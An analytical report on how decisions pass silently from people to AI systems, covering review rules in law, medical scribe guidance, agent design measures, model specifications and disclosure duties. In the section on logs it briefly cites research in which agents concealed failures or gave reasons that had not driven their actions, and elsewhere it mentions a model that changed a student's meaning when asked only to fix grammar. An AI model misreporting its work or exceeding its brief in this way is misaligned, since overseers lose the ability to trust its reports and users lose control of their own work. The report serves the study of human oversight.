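State officials approved the rules in September 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. Businesses that use technology to make such decisions will then have to tell people, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

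Training could satisfy the first requirement for the loan officer, and a clear policy on overrides could satisfy the third. She would probably fail the second, because reading a ranking and clicking is not an analysis of the other relevant information. (Federal financial privacy law takes much bank data outside California's privacy statute, so in practice the test may matter more to landlords and employers. The example assumes that it applies.)

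The second requirement comes closest of these tests to the definition of exercising judgment, since analysing the output together with other evidence is much the same as weighing reasons for and against. But the regulations set no minimum time and do not require the reviewer to record her reasons. The bank could put each applicant's income and debts on the same screen as the ranking and argue that she had analysed all three, which would be hard for an outsider to disprove.

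### The letter that was not a decision

European, British and Californian rules protect people from decisions that nobody considered. But in an Australian tax case, a man lost the benefit of a letter he had relied on because there was no human thought behind it.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the taxpayer owed a large amount of tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office wrote to him, agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by the end of January. The letter said this included interest. He paid on time, but the office later demanded more interest and said it had sent the letter in error. An officer had typed some details into a template-letter system and not checked the finished text.

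The Full Federal Court found for the tax office, two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no officer had concluded that the taxpayer should be let off the remaining interest. Nobody had therefore made that decision in law, and the letter did not bind the office.

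Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision has to keep up with technology, because government departments already use automated systems to make decisions in bulk without any human mental process. In his view, it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if an official could send out something that any recipient would take for a decision, then disown it by saying he had not engaged his mind. He thought that whether there was a decision should depend on all the circumstances, including that the officer had deliberately started the process that produced the letter.

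The majority's rule reasonably guards against a faulty template waiving millions of dollars that no official meant to waive. But only the agency knows what its officer was thinking, so the rule lets it rely on evidence that the taxpayer can hardly challenge. When the agency sends a letter unread, the rule also puts the loss on the person who believed it. Kerr's approach seems better for letters that people act on, though an agency would then need some way to correct obvious errors quickly.

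The High Court declined to hear an appeal. The ruling's reach is limited because some Australian statutes, including those on migration and social security, let an official make decisions by computer, and under those statutes the output counts as the official's own decision.

*Pintarich* is also a clear example of silent delegation. The officer meant to send a letter about a payment and did not know he was also letting the template settle a question about interest.

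If the loan officer worked for a public lender under the same rule, her fastest approvals might not legally count as decisions, and a borrower who had already signed for a house could discover that nobody had agreed to lend him the money. A private bank would have a much harder time arguing that it never agreed to the loan, because contract law generally holds people to what their words and conduct would reasonably mean to others, whatever they were thinking.

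### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the problem earlier, by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the loan officer's ranking system would probably qualify.

Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversight be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

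These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in listed areas such as credit, employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the loan officer's bank has no obligation under Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to it.

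Even after that date, Article 14 will mostly govern what the officer can do. A bank could buy a system with a clear override button, send her on a course about automation bias, and still give her 200 files an hour. The provider might have fully met its duty, but the bank's position would be weaker, because a target that leaves 18 seconds per file is hard to describe as support for oversight.

Requiring people to be aware of automation bias may also achieve little. Warnings from Röttger and colleagues did not noticeably change how writers handled AI text, though properly trained loan officers might do better than people who read a pop-up.

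The AI Act requires an actual check in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other biometric data, the organisation using it generally cannot act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Checking every loan application this way would be expensive, but a bank could do it for those closest to the cut-off.

### Medical notes and the "drafting fiction"

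In medicine, official guidance often assumes that clinicians will review what an AI system writes. AI scribes listen to a consultation and write a summary for the patient's record, and a clinician is supposed to check and sign the summary. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems. Only 13 dealt directly with AI scribes. The other 61 covered related matters, such as medical devices, privacy and the general use of AI, that could affect how clinicians use scribes.

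Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for a pattern across these documents, in which the AI system's text remains a provisional draft until a clinician reviews and authenticates it. In law, a fiction is a convention that treats something as true so that a system can work, and the word does not imply dishonesty. Here the convention lets everyone treat a signed note as the clinician's own. This helps patients, who learn that a professional will check the record, and hospitals, which know who is responsible for it.

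In the 13 documents on scribes, the main safeguard against errors is the clinician's review. Australian guidance requires the clinician to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". Other documents describe errors the clinician has to catch, including invented diagnoses, omitted treatment steps and a "does" that should be "does not". A test in south-west England found errors in summaries from every product it examined, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software.

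Yet few of the documents specify how long a proper review should take, how a clinic should make time for it, or whether the clinician should check the note against her memory, a transcript or the recording. The choice of source matters because a doctor who sees 30 patients a day may not remember whether the ninth one said the pain spread to the arm. If she relies on the note to remind her, she can't then use her memory to check it.

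Some guidance goes further than a general duty to check. Ontario's privacy regulator wants systems to flag notes that nobody has reviewed and prevent their disclosure until someone has. This stops an unsigned note from being treated as finished, but doesn't show whether a clinician who signed a note actually read it. Atiku recommends that future guidance define a reasonable standard of verification, protect time for it, and require organisations to monitor and report errors.

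The analysis is limited because Atiku coded the documents alone and chose them through a targeted search. It also covers what the documents require rather than what clinicians do, so it is evidence of a gap in the rules. Many clinicians may check their notes carefully without being told how.

The number of errors clinicians would need to catch is also uncertain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, used AI models to look for errors in notes from three scribes already in use, and 618 findings remained after two models tried to refute them. Clinicians checked small samples of these findings and upheld nearly all of those they checked. But the count depended heavily on the method. With the same strict instructions, one model working alone flagged 27.8% of the notes and the other flagged 54.8%. Even at the lower rate, a clinician who signs notes without reading them would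 regularly approve mistakes.

If lending rules followed the same pattern, each AI recommendation would be a draft until the loan officer's click made it final. Her 18 seconds of review would matter only if something went wrong, and then mainly as evidence against her. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the company is responsible for inadequate review, because it makes the decision an automated one. Holding the person who signs responsible gives her a reason to be careful, but it is unfair if her employer has not given her enough time.

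### The person the decision is about

All of these tests, apart from Kerr's dissent, focus on what the official or reviewer did, knew or could have done. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for the same focus. Ji accepts that AI advice can weaken a professional's judgment, but argues that the central question also includes whether the person subject to the decision "retains room to understand, question, and reshape" what is being decided.

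The objection applies to the loan officer. Suppose the bank gives her ten minutes per file, and she reads everything and agrees with the system's refusals. Her involvement is now meaningful under every test, but a refused applicant may know no more than before. If a gap in his employment counted against him, for example, he may have no opportunity to explain that he was caring for a parent.

UK law can even leave him with fewer rights if the officer reviews his file diligently than if she rubber-stamps it. The specific safeguards in the 2025 Act, including the right to contest the outcome, apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement. He may have other protections. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's public authorities, notes that wider data protection law and public-sector rules often require human review and transparency even when a human is meaningfully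 involved. But these protections are less direct, and the public-sector rules don't apply to a private bank.

The tests also take account of the person affected. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU interpreted "decision" broadly so that people like OQ could find out how an agency had scored them. Whether Article 22 applies depends on the quality of the review, so a worthless sign-off gives the applicant a right to challenge the outcome. A reviewer who considers a file properly may also notice the employment gap and ask about it, which can help even an applicant who never learns that he has a right of appeal.

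This threshold is weak because it ties his rights to something he cannot observe. He doesn't know whether the officer took 18 seconds or ten minutes, and the bank has a strong incentive to make her review sound thorough. Legislators could avoid this by giving people a right to reasons and a fresh review after any significant decision in which an AI system played a substantial part, however much a human was involved. That would cost lenders more, and many applicants would never use it, but nobody would first have to prove how the officer reached her decision.

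Ji would consider even this incomplete, because a right to challenge a decision usually begins after someone else has decided what counts as a good outcome. An applicant might persuade the bank to correct his income and rise above the cut-off, without being able to question whether the ranking measures the right thing.

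## Which design measures keep delegation visible, and do they work?

Courts and regulators usually examine a sign-off after someone has complained about the result. The people who build and install AI systems can act earlier by limiting what a system decides, pausing it while it works, or marking what it has done. These measures can make delegation explicit without getting anyone to exercise judgment, as when a user sees every change highlighted and clicks "accept all".

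Designers have many proposals for keeping delegation visible but little evidence on whether they work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, observes that most discussion of overseeing AI relies on either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or high-level argument.

### Permissions and delegation contracts

The simplest limits are technical. An agent that can read a mailbox but not send from it cannot promise a supplier anything by email, even if its user isn't paying attention. But an assistant that is allowed to edit an analyst's draft can delete a caveat as well as correct a comma, because the same permission covers both.

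A scope agreed in words can be more specific. OpenAI (2025) required one in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The scope sets out which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved account. Before booking, the assistant lists its proposed plan, including non-stop flights, three nights near Canary Wharf and a total budget of $4,000.

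The user had mentioned neither a budget nor non-stop flights. The list lets her change both choices, which the assistant would otherwise have made silently, but she may still accept the $4,000 budget just because it is on the screen. The same document calls for scopes in a fixed format, so that software can enforce and audit them, and for a time limit after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

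An organisation whose agent handles thousands of cases needs a more permanent record. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes a "delegation contract", which is an internal authorisation, not a legal agreement. It records the agent's purpose, permissions and level of autonomy, the evidence it needs before acting, the conditions under which it must stop, and when someone must approve the arrangement again. Holmström's main example is an agent that answers customers' billing questions.

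| Level of autonomy | What the agent may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Draft a reply that cites the invoice | Checking, editing and sending the reply |
| Conditional automation | Send a standard reply if the records match, the company has approved the wording and no warning sign appears | Exceptions, hardship claims, fee waivers and repeated complaints |
| Delegated execution | Reply and close the case without prior approval, for a narrow class of routine cases | Monitoring, investigating incidents, and renewing or withdrawing the agent's authority |

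Holmström worries that companies move down this table without deciding to. A manager adds a one-click "send" button to save time, and the agent's drafts become the company's replies. Under a delegation contract, each move requires a new authorisation based on evidence from that workflow, and success at a similar task isn't enough. Holmström cites a field experiment in which GPT-4, an older model, improved management consultants' speed and quality on some tasks but made their answers less accurate on another managerial task. An agent that explains invoices well may still misjudge whether a customer is in financial hardship.

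*Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems* (Howarth, 2026) proposes adding a check at the moment of action. Before taking a consequential step, the system or a person would confirm that the case still falls within the authorised range. It may fall outside that range if uncertainty is high, someone's rights are affected, the result is irreversible or the person affected objects. The check guards against applying a limit to a case that nobody had in mind when writing the limit.

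Both proposals are conceptual and give reasons to expect a benefit without measuring one. They also take staff time, since Holmström wants a review after every model update, prompt change, policy change or incident. Holmström considers the contracts less important for one-off drafting, where the organisation transfers no authority to the system. That would exempt the analyst's request to tidy up her report, even though a council may close a programme based on that report. A contract also makes delegation explicit only to people who have read it. A billing clerk who hasn't may not know that the agent decides which customers count as repeat complainers.

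### Asking for the person's view first

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept an AI system's answer. Usually they must commit to their own answer before they see the system's, which is meant to prevent anchoring.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of presenting AI suggestions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. One design had participants decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

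*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends asking people to record their view before they see the AI's answer, and letting them choose whether and when to see it. A recorded view leaves an audit trail. If the analyst writes down how she would treat the dropouts and later reports the opposite, she or her manager can see that something changed her mind.

Recent experiments suggest that committing to a view before seeing the AI's offers limited protection on judgment calls. In the Greenfields trial, Claude Code's lean shifted choices by 53 points even when analysts had already stated a preference, compared with 72 points across all the analytical decisions. Writers in Röttger and colleagues' first study wrote down their own views first but left most of the AI paragraphs unedited.

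Neither study randomly assigned people to commit first, so neither measures the effect of committing. The analysts who stated a preference may have cared more about those decisions, in which case committing may have helped even less than the gap between 53 and 72 suggests. The task may also matter, because participants in the 2021 experiment could catch a wrong suggestion, while the Greenfields options contained no errors.

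For silent delegation, a more basic limit is that software can ask for a person's view only on a decision that someone has identified. Before tidying the draft, an assistant could ask the analyst how sure she is that closing the programme would save money, then compare its edits with her reply. But its designers would have to know that they should ask about confidence. The measure therefore suits recurring decisions, such as how to treat dropouts in programme evaluations. For other decisions, it risks becoming a questionnaire that people rush through.

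### Stopping at judgment calls

An agent can also pause when it reaches a decision. In one form of this, which Mitchell and colleagues call "action gating", the agent cannot take a consequential step until the user has explicitly verified it, and it may offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. They also suggest asking short questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Users can't answer that by clicking "yes", although a tired user could still type something meaningless.

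Suppose the analyst's agent stops when it has to decide whether to include the dropouts. It reports that the programme appears to raise earnings by 9% without them and by 2% with them, and asks which estimate suits her question. She now knows that there is a decision to make and how much it changes the estimate. If the two figures had been 9% and 8.8%, the agent could reasonably have chosen one, carried on and mentioned the choice at the end. Running the analysis both ways gives the agent a reason to stop that doesn't depend on its own sense of what matters. However, the agent still has to recognise that there are two ways to run the analysis, and it can't compute a similar figure when the choice is how to word a sentence in a report.

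Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that when an agent reaches a judgment call, it should present the strongest case for each option. An analyst who reads both arguments can weigh them and see that the choice is contested, not routine.

The trial doesn't show whether this would work, because every participant's agent argued for one side. A follow-up could randomly assign some analysts an agent that presents both cases, while a hidden coin flip still decides which option the agent privately favours. If the flip rate fell from 72 points to 20, two-sided presentation would have removed most of the agent's influence. It probably wouldn't remove all of it, because the agent would still choose which two options to present, which to put first and how well to argue for each.

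Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that people stop checking once a single coherent explanation satisfies their wish for an answer. In a system of several AI agents, they would have one act as a "devil's advocate" and show the user where the agents disagree, instead of merging the agents' work into one summary. They warn that models that are too similar will only appear to debate. That seems a serious obstacle, given that Claude Code made the same five choices in 91% of the Greenfields runs when it had no assigned view.

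Xu and colleagues distinguish useful friction, which makes people compare arguments, from a cluttered screen or a slow program, which only annoys them. Their evidence that useful friction improves decisions comes mostly from psychology. For their own data, they sorted 1,223 research papers by topic and found that 67.3% of those published in early 2026 favoured frictionless design. That figure describes researchers' interests and doesn't measure what helps users. They also explain that the idea will be hard to test. People who face conflicting arguments should look back and forth between them more, but confused people do that too, so eye-tracking alone can't distinguish careful comparison from confusion.

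Two-sided presentation adds reading time at every stop. It can also mislead when one option is better than the other. A capable model can write an impressive case for a poor method, and a reader who sees two arguments of equal length may conclude that the question is open.

### Tracked changes, assumptions, logs and undo

Measures that act after the work is done don't interrupt it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole batch as a "diff", which marks every change from the old version. Reviewing related changes together makes it easier to see their combined effect. A reader who sees a deleted caveat and an added "will" on the same page can notice that both make the report sound more certain, which she might miss if she approved them separately on different days.

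A diff shows what changed in a file but not the choices behind new work. If an agent writes an analysis from scratch, every line is new, so the analyst learns little from seeing them all marked. A list of assumptions would be more useful and would take a minute to read, with entries such as "I left out the people who quit" or "I counted earnings before tax". In a 2025 document, OpenAI told its models to do something like this when a user's intent is unclear, by making a safe guess, stating the assumptions, and asking questions where appropriate.

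The agent writes this account itself, so it can list only the choices it identified as choices, and it may describe them wrongly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking the account against the raw log of the agent's actions, citing research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons that hadn't driven their actions. Few analysts would have the time to do this checking themselves.

Logs are easy to keep but tedious to read. Howarth calls some of them "technically rich yet institutionally poor", because they record every operation without showing where a decision passed from a person to the system. A log of the analyst's session might show only that the assistant modified line 14 at 16:52. An entry that kept the delegation visible would record that the assistant replaced "may" with "will" without being asked, and that she accepted this along with 39 other changes in a single click.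 That entry would help a councillor who later asked where the word came from, but it would help the analyst before she sent the report only if something prompted her to look.

Being able to undo an action reduces the harm from mistakes. In another of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Backups and trial runs work the same way, and all of these measures are worth having because they protect people who weren't paying attention at the time. But people can't undo a change they haven't discovered, and restoring the old file doesn't reverse a council vote that relied on the changed one.

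### Forty changes in one report

Suppose the assistant makes 40 changes to the analyst's two-page report. Most fix spelling, punctuation and clumsy word order, but three alter the meaning. The assistant deletes the caveat about the first year, changes "may save money" to "will save money", and shortens "participants who finished the programme earned more" to "participants earned more".

One design marks all 40 changes, so nothing is hidden and the software doesn't decide which ones matter. But the analyst has to find the three that change the meaning among 37 minor ones, and after a dozen commas she may well click "accept all". The testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests likewise refused fewer planted commands as a session went on. If the analyst accepts everything unread, the assistant has still silently decided those three changes.

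The other design marks only those three. The analyst can consider them properly in a couple of minutes, restore the caveat and put back "may". However, the software first has to sort out which of the 40 changes alter the meaning, which is itself a judgment call. Suppose one of the unmarked changes replaced "clients" with "cases". The software treats this as style, but the programme's staff, who have argued for years about what to call the people they serve, would not. The analyst never sees the change, and the missing mark suggests to her that the meaning is unchanged.

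Sorting is also likely to fail on the changes that matter most, particularly if the same model edits and sorts. A model that wrote "will" to tidy a sentence may well label the change as tidying. Kaliutau's AI judges often missed such changes in rewritten passages.

The number of meaning-changing edits that the analyst can expect to consider is

*C* = *m*·*s*·*a*

where *m* is the number of such edits, *s* is the share of them that the software marks, and *a* is the probability that she properly considers any given mark. Marking more changes raises *s* but lowers *a*. The values below are invented to show how the two pull against each other.

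| Design | *s* | *a* | Expected number considered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks all 40 changes | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Marks the 10 likeliest to alter meaning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Marks 3, and always picks the right ones | 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Marks 3, and gets two of them right | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Marking three changes is best if the software sorts perfectly, which it does here only because the example supplies the answer. If the software sorts imperfectly, marking ten does slightly better. If her attention fell more slowly than the table assumes, so that *a* was still 0.7 at 40 marks, marking everything would beat both marking ten and marking three with imperfect sorting. A designer would need to measure how fast real users' attention falls.

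No setting removes the difficulty, because too many prompts lead people to approve automatically and too few leave the system to decide what is important. But the analyst can take back part of that decision by telling the software to mark any change that removes a limitation, alters how certain she sounds or renames a group of people. The software still does the sorting, but by her rules and with her knowledge. A full record of all 40 changes, one click away, would also let her check the sorting now and then, and she might find that she had left something off her list.

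### Rules for the model's own behaviour

Developers can also train a model to leave decisions to the user. This training applies in any product that uses the model, and users don't have to do anything until the model prompts them for input.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. This partly invites models to fill gaps, so its conditions matter. One of the document's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

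The rule closest to silent delegation applies when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should then disclose its assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. The document also limits what a model may conclude from memory. It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, or let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction. If the analyst once asked for a punchy press release, the assistant shouldn't assume that she wants punchy reports.

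Another passage addresses the common excuse that the user would have agreed anyway. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In the analyst's case, an assistant confident that she would approve of "will" should still let her approve it.

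The 2025 version bars the model from pursuing goals that its instructions neither state nor logically require. For instance, an assistant may advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague but may not message the colleague itself. Under the same version, models should also tailor their actions narrowly to the objective and keep side effects small. In the 2026 version, OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the user level, so users can now explicitly waive it. This respects their autonomy, but a user who waives it with a broad instruction may not foresee which side effects she has accepted.

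These rules involve the same trade-off as the marks on the report. The 2025 document asked models to avoid trivial clarifying questions, and warned that a scope so narrow that it needs constant confirmation "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The 2026 rule leaves the model to decide what is unclear, sensitive or costly. Changed bank details are an easy case because almost anyone would want to know about them. A change from "may" to "will" is harder, because it costs nothing and the model making it would probably treat it as clear. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes the new examples in general, finding that many have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

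Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude as placing more emphasis on character and virtue. An outsider can test a rule more easily than a character trait, for example by changing a supplier's bank details and seeing whether the agent asks. A model with a settled habit of respecting other people's decisions might do better in situations that no rule covers, but the habit would be harder to verify in advance.

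Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. As KIberblick notes, OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover everything from tone to the chain of command, so a model could score well overall and still rarely disclose its assumptions. They also predate the October 2026 rules. Pochampally's benchmark provides more direct evidence. Every model in it chose to ask less often when it carried out tasks than when it judged proposed actions.

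### Supporting the people who oversee agents

All of these measures except technical limits eventually depend on a person who is awake, knows the subject and has time to look. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes these conditions, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument extends Bainbridge's point that skills fade with disuse, applying it to people who mostly approve an agent's work.

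Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't demonstrate it in any product. Developers train and evaluate systems partly on users' approval, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly. A system trained on their approvals could learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful.

One set of proposals for countering silent delegation divides into checks on how well people oversee an AI agent and changes to how those people work. Employers could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether people disagree with the agent less as its work becomes more complex, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training.

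Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss, or one could reach the council. Planted errors also can't test whether a reviewer weighs judgment calls. To test that, an employer could show colleagues the same case with the assistant favoring different conclusions, but outside a training exercise this would mean giving some of them advice chosen at random.

To prevent skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The analyst might estimate one programme's effect by hand every few months to stay familiar with the choices her agent usually makes. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and shifts for long-running tasks. These measures don't rely on the overseer to notice that she is tired. However, they slow the work, which an employer may be reluctant to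 accept after buying an agent to speed things up.

Monitoring has other drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to assess performance. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people are rewarded for it. If a bank praised loan officers for long reviews, some would leave files open without reading them.

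Two objections bear on whether these measures are necessary. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works through a multi-step plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and their claim that the damage has already begun relies heavily on self-reports and early studies. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these help but point out that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the user's judgment.

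*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and does not test its proposals, but the case for some of them is strong even without tests. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop targets that reward output over scrutiny, and to give the power to approve only to people who don't gain from approval. A loan officer with a target of 200 files an hour has 18 seconds for each, whether her screen shows only the bank's recommendation or the best arguments on both sides.

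## Which rules require AI's part in a text or decision to be disclosed?

Employers can decide whether to keep logs or mark an AI system's changes, but some laws, courts, journals and software projects require people to disclose that AI played a part in a text or decision.

Some disclosure rules inform the user working with the AI system, some inform the institution (the employer, court or journal) that will answer for the work, and some inform the public who read it. The analyst's report needs all three kinds of disclosure. She needs to know that her assistant wrote "will", her manager needs to know, before the city relies on the report, that AI edited it, and residents need to know this when they read the case for closing the programme.

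### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The consolidated text of Article 50, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, contains four main duties. Some apply to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and others to deployers, which use them professionally.

| Duty | Who must act | Who finds out | What they find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of interaction | Provider | The user | That she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
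| Machine-readable marking | Provider | Anyone with a suitable detector | That AI generated or manipulated the content |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | People exposed to the system | That the system is operating |
| Visible labelling of deepfakes and some published text | Deployer | The public | That AI generated or manipulated the content |

The first duty does little to help the analyst, who already knows she is using an AI system. Article 50 does not require the assistant to show her which words it changed.

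It doesn't require her to tell her employer either. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the deployer is the organisation, not the employee who uses AI under its instructions. The city could therefore have to provide a label for the public because the analyst used an AI assistant, even if she never told anyone about it.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The EU was still drafting common technical standards for the marks when the rules took effect, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

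### Edits that need no mark

Providers do not have to mark output to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count grammar correction and light polishing as standard editing. An edit goes beyond standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

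In the analyst's report, correcting "the figures shows" is clearly exempt. Deleting the caveat and changing "may" to "will" affect the meaning, so they probably go beyond standard editing. A provider could still argue that changing one verb in a two-page report is not a substantial alteration. The European Commission leaves that question to case-by-case assessment.

The exemption depends on what the system did, not on what the user requested. Abdulhai and colleagues asked a model to correct a student's grammar, and it reversed the student's comparison, which went beyond standard editing. The exemption also covers some changes that people would have refused. The European Commission lists noise reduction and sharpening for clarity among exempt edits, so YouTube's unannounced processing of creators' videos would probably have needed no mark.

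### What a watermark can detect

A provider can hardly assess the meaning of every edit, so marking everything a model writes is simpler. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company does this with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

A language model chooses each word from a list of candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it could choose "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which. With watermarking, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved by checking whether a long series of choices fits the pattern.

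The strength of the watermark depends on how many free choices the model made, regardless of what they meant. If the assistant makes 40 small corrections to the analyst's report, nearly all the words are still hers, and there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected. Article 50 could therefore require a mark for the change to "will" even if the watermark doesn't reveal it. Conversely, the European Commission lists translations as exempt, but Claude's translations carry a watermark because the model chose every word.

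Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Most people can't check for a watermark because the text detector is in private preview for regulators, media organisations, researchers and certain others, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A resident reading the analyst's report would have to rely on a visible label.

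### Published text that a person has reviewed

Deployers must put a visible label on AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The analyst's report would fall under this rule if the city posted it on its website, but not if it stayed on an internal network. The city can omit the label if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

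The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment. The reviewer must at least check the facts. A spell-check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. The exemption depends on what the reviewer actually did, as do the legal tests of human involvement in decisions about individuals.

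Suppose the analyst's manager reads the report carefully, checks every figure and approves it. Because she has actually reviewed it, the city can publish it without a label. But she hasn't seen the first draft, so she has no reason to suspect that the analyst originally wrote "may", and a fact-check won't flag "will" if the evidence leaves some room for it. The city can therefore publish the report without anyone having judged the change from "may" to "will".

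The review also has to come after any substantive AI edits. If the city's press office has an AI system make the approved report punchier, the exemption no longer applies if the substance changes. The city would have to label the new version or, presumably, review it again.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a review took place. The European Commission has accepted the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) as an adequate way to show compliance, and counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. The code lets media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must have a review policy, identify who is responsible, and outline their staff and procedures for review, but they do not have to document the review of any individual text.

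This spares small organisations a lot of paperwork. But if a regulator doubts that anyone at the city read the analyst's report, the city might only be able to show a policy that required someone to read it. A short note of who read which version, and when, would be better evidence.

### Two judges whose staff used AI

The 2025 case of two US federal judges shows how disclosure can fail inside an institution. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that orders issued by Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi misquoted state law, referred to people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. After an inquiry by Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, both judges admitted that their staff had used generative AI.

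Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of both the chambers and the law school. The intern's explicit delegation was therefore silent from Neals's perspective. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that a law clerk in Wingate's chambers used the AI search tool Perplexity, and that an early draft went onto the court's docket before anyone had reviewed it.

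The two judges responded differently. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, and printed copies of all cited cases must be attached. Neals banned clerks and interns, in writing, from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and adopted several levels of review. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors said courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

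Wingate's remedy of having cases printed seems sounder than the ban. It works even if nobody admits to using AI, because a clerk cannot print a case that doesn't exist. The ban depends on compliance, and the intern had already ignored one prohibition. But the printed cases would help less if the AI system had picked a real precedent over an equally relevant one that supported the opposite result.

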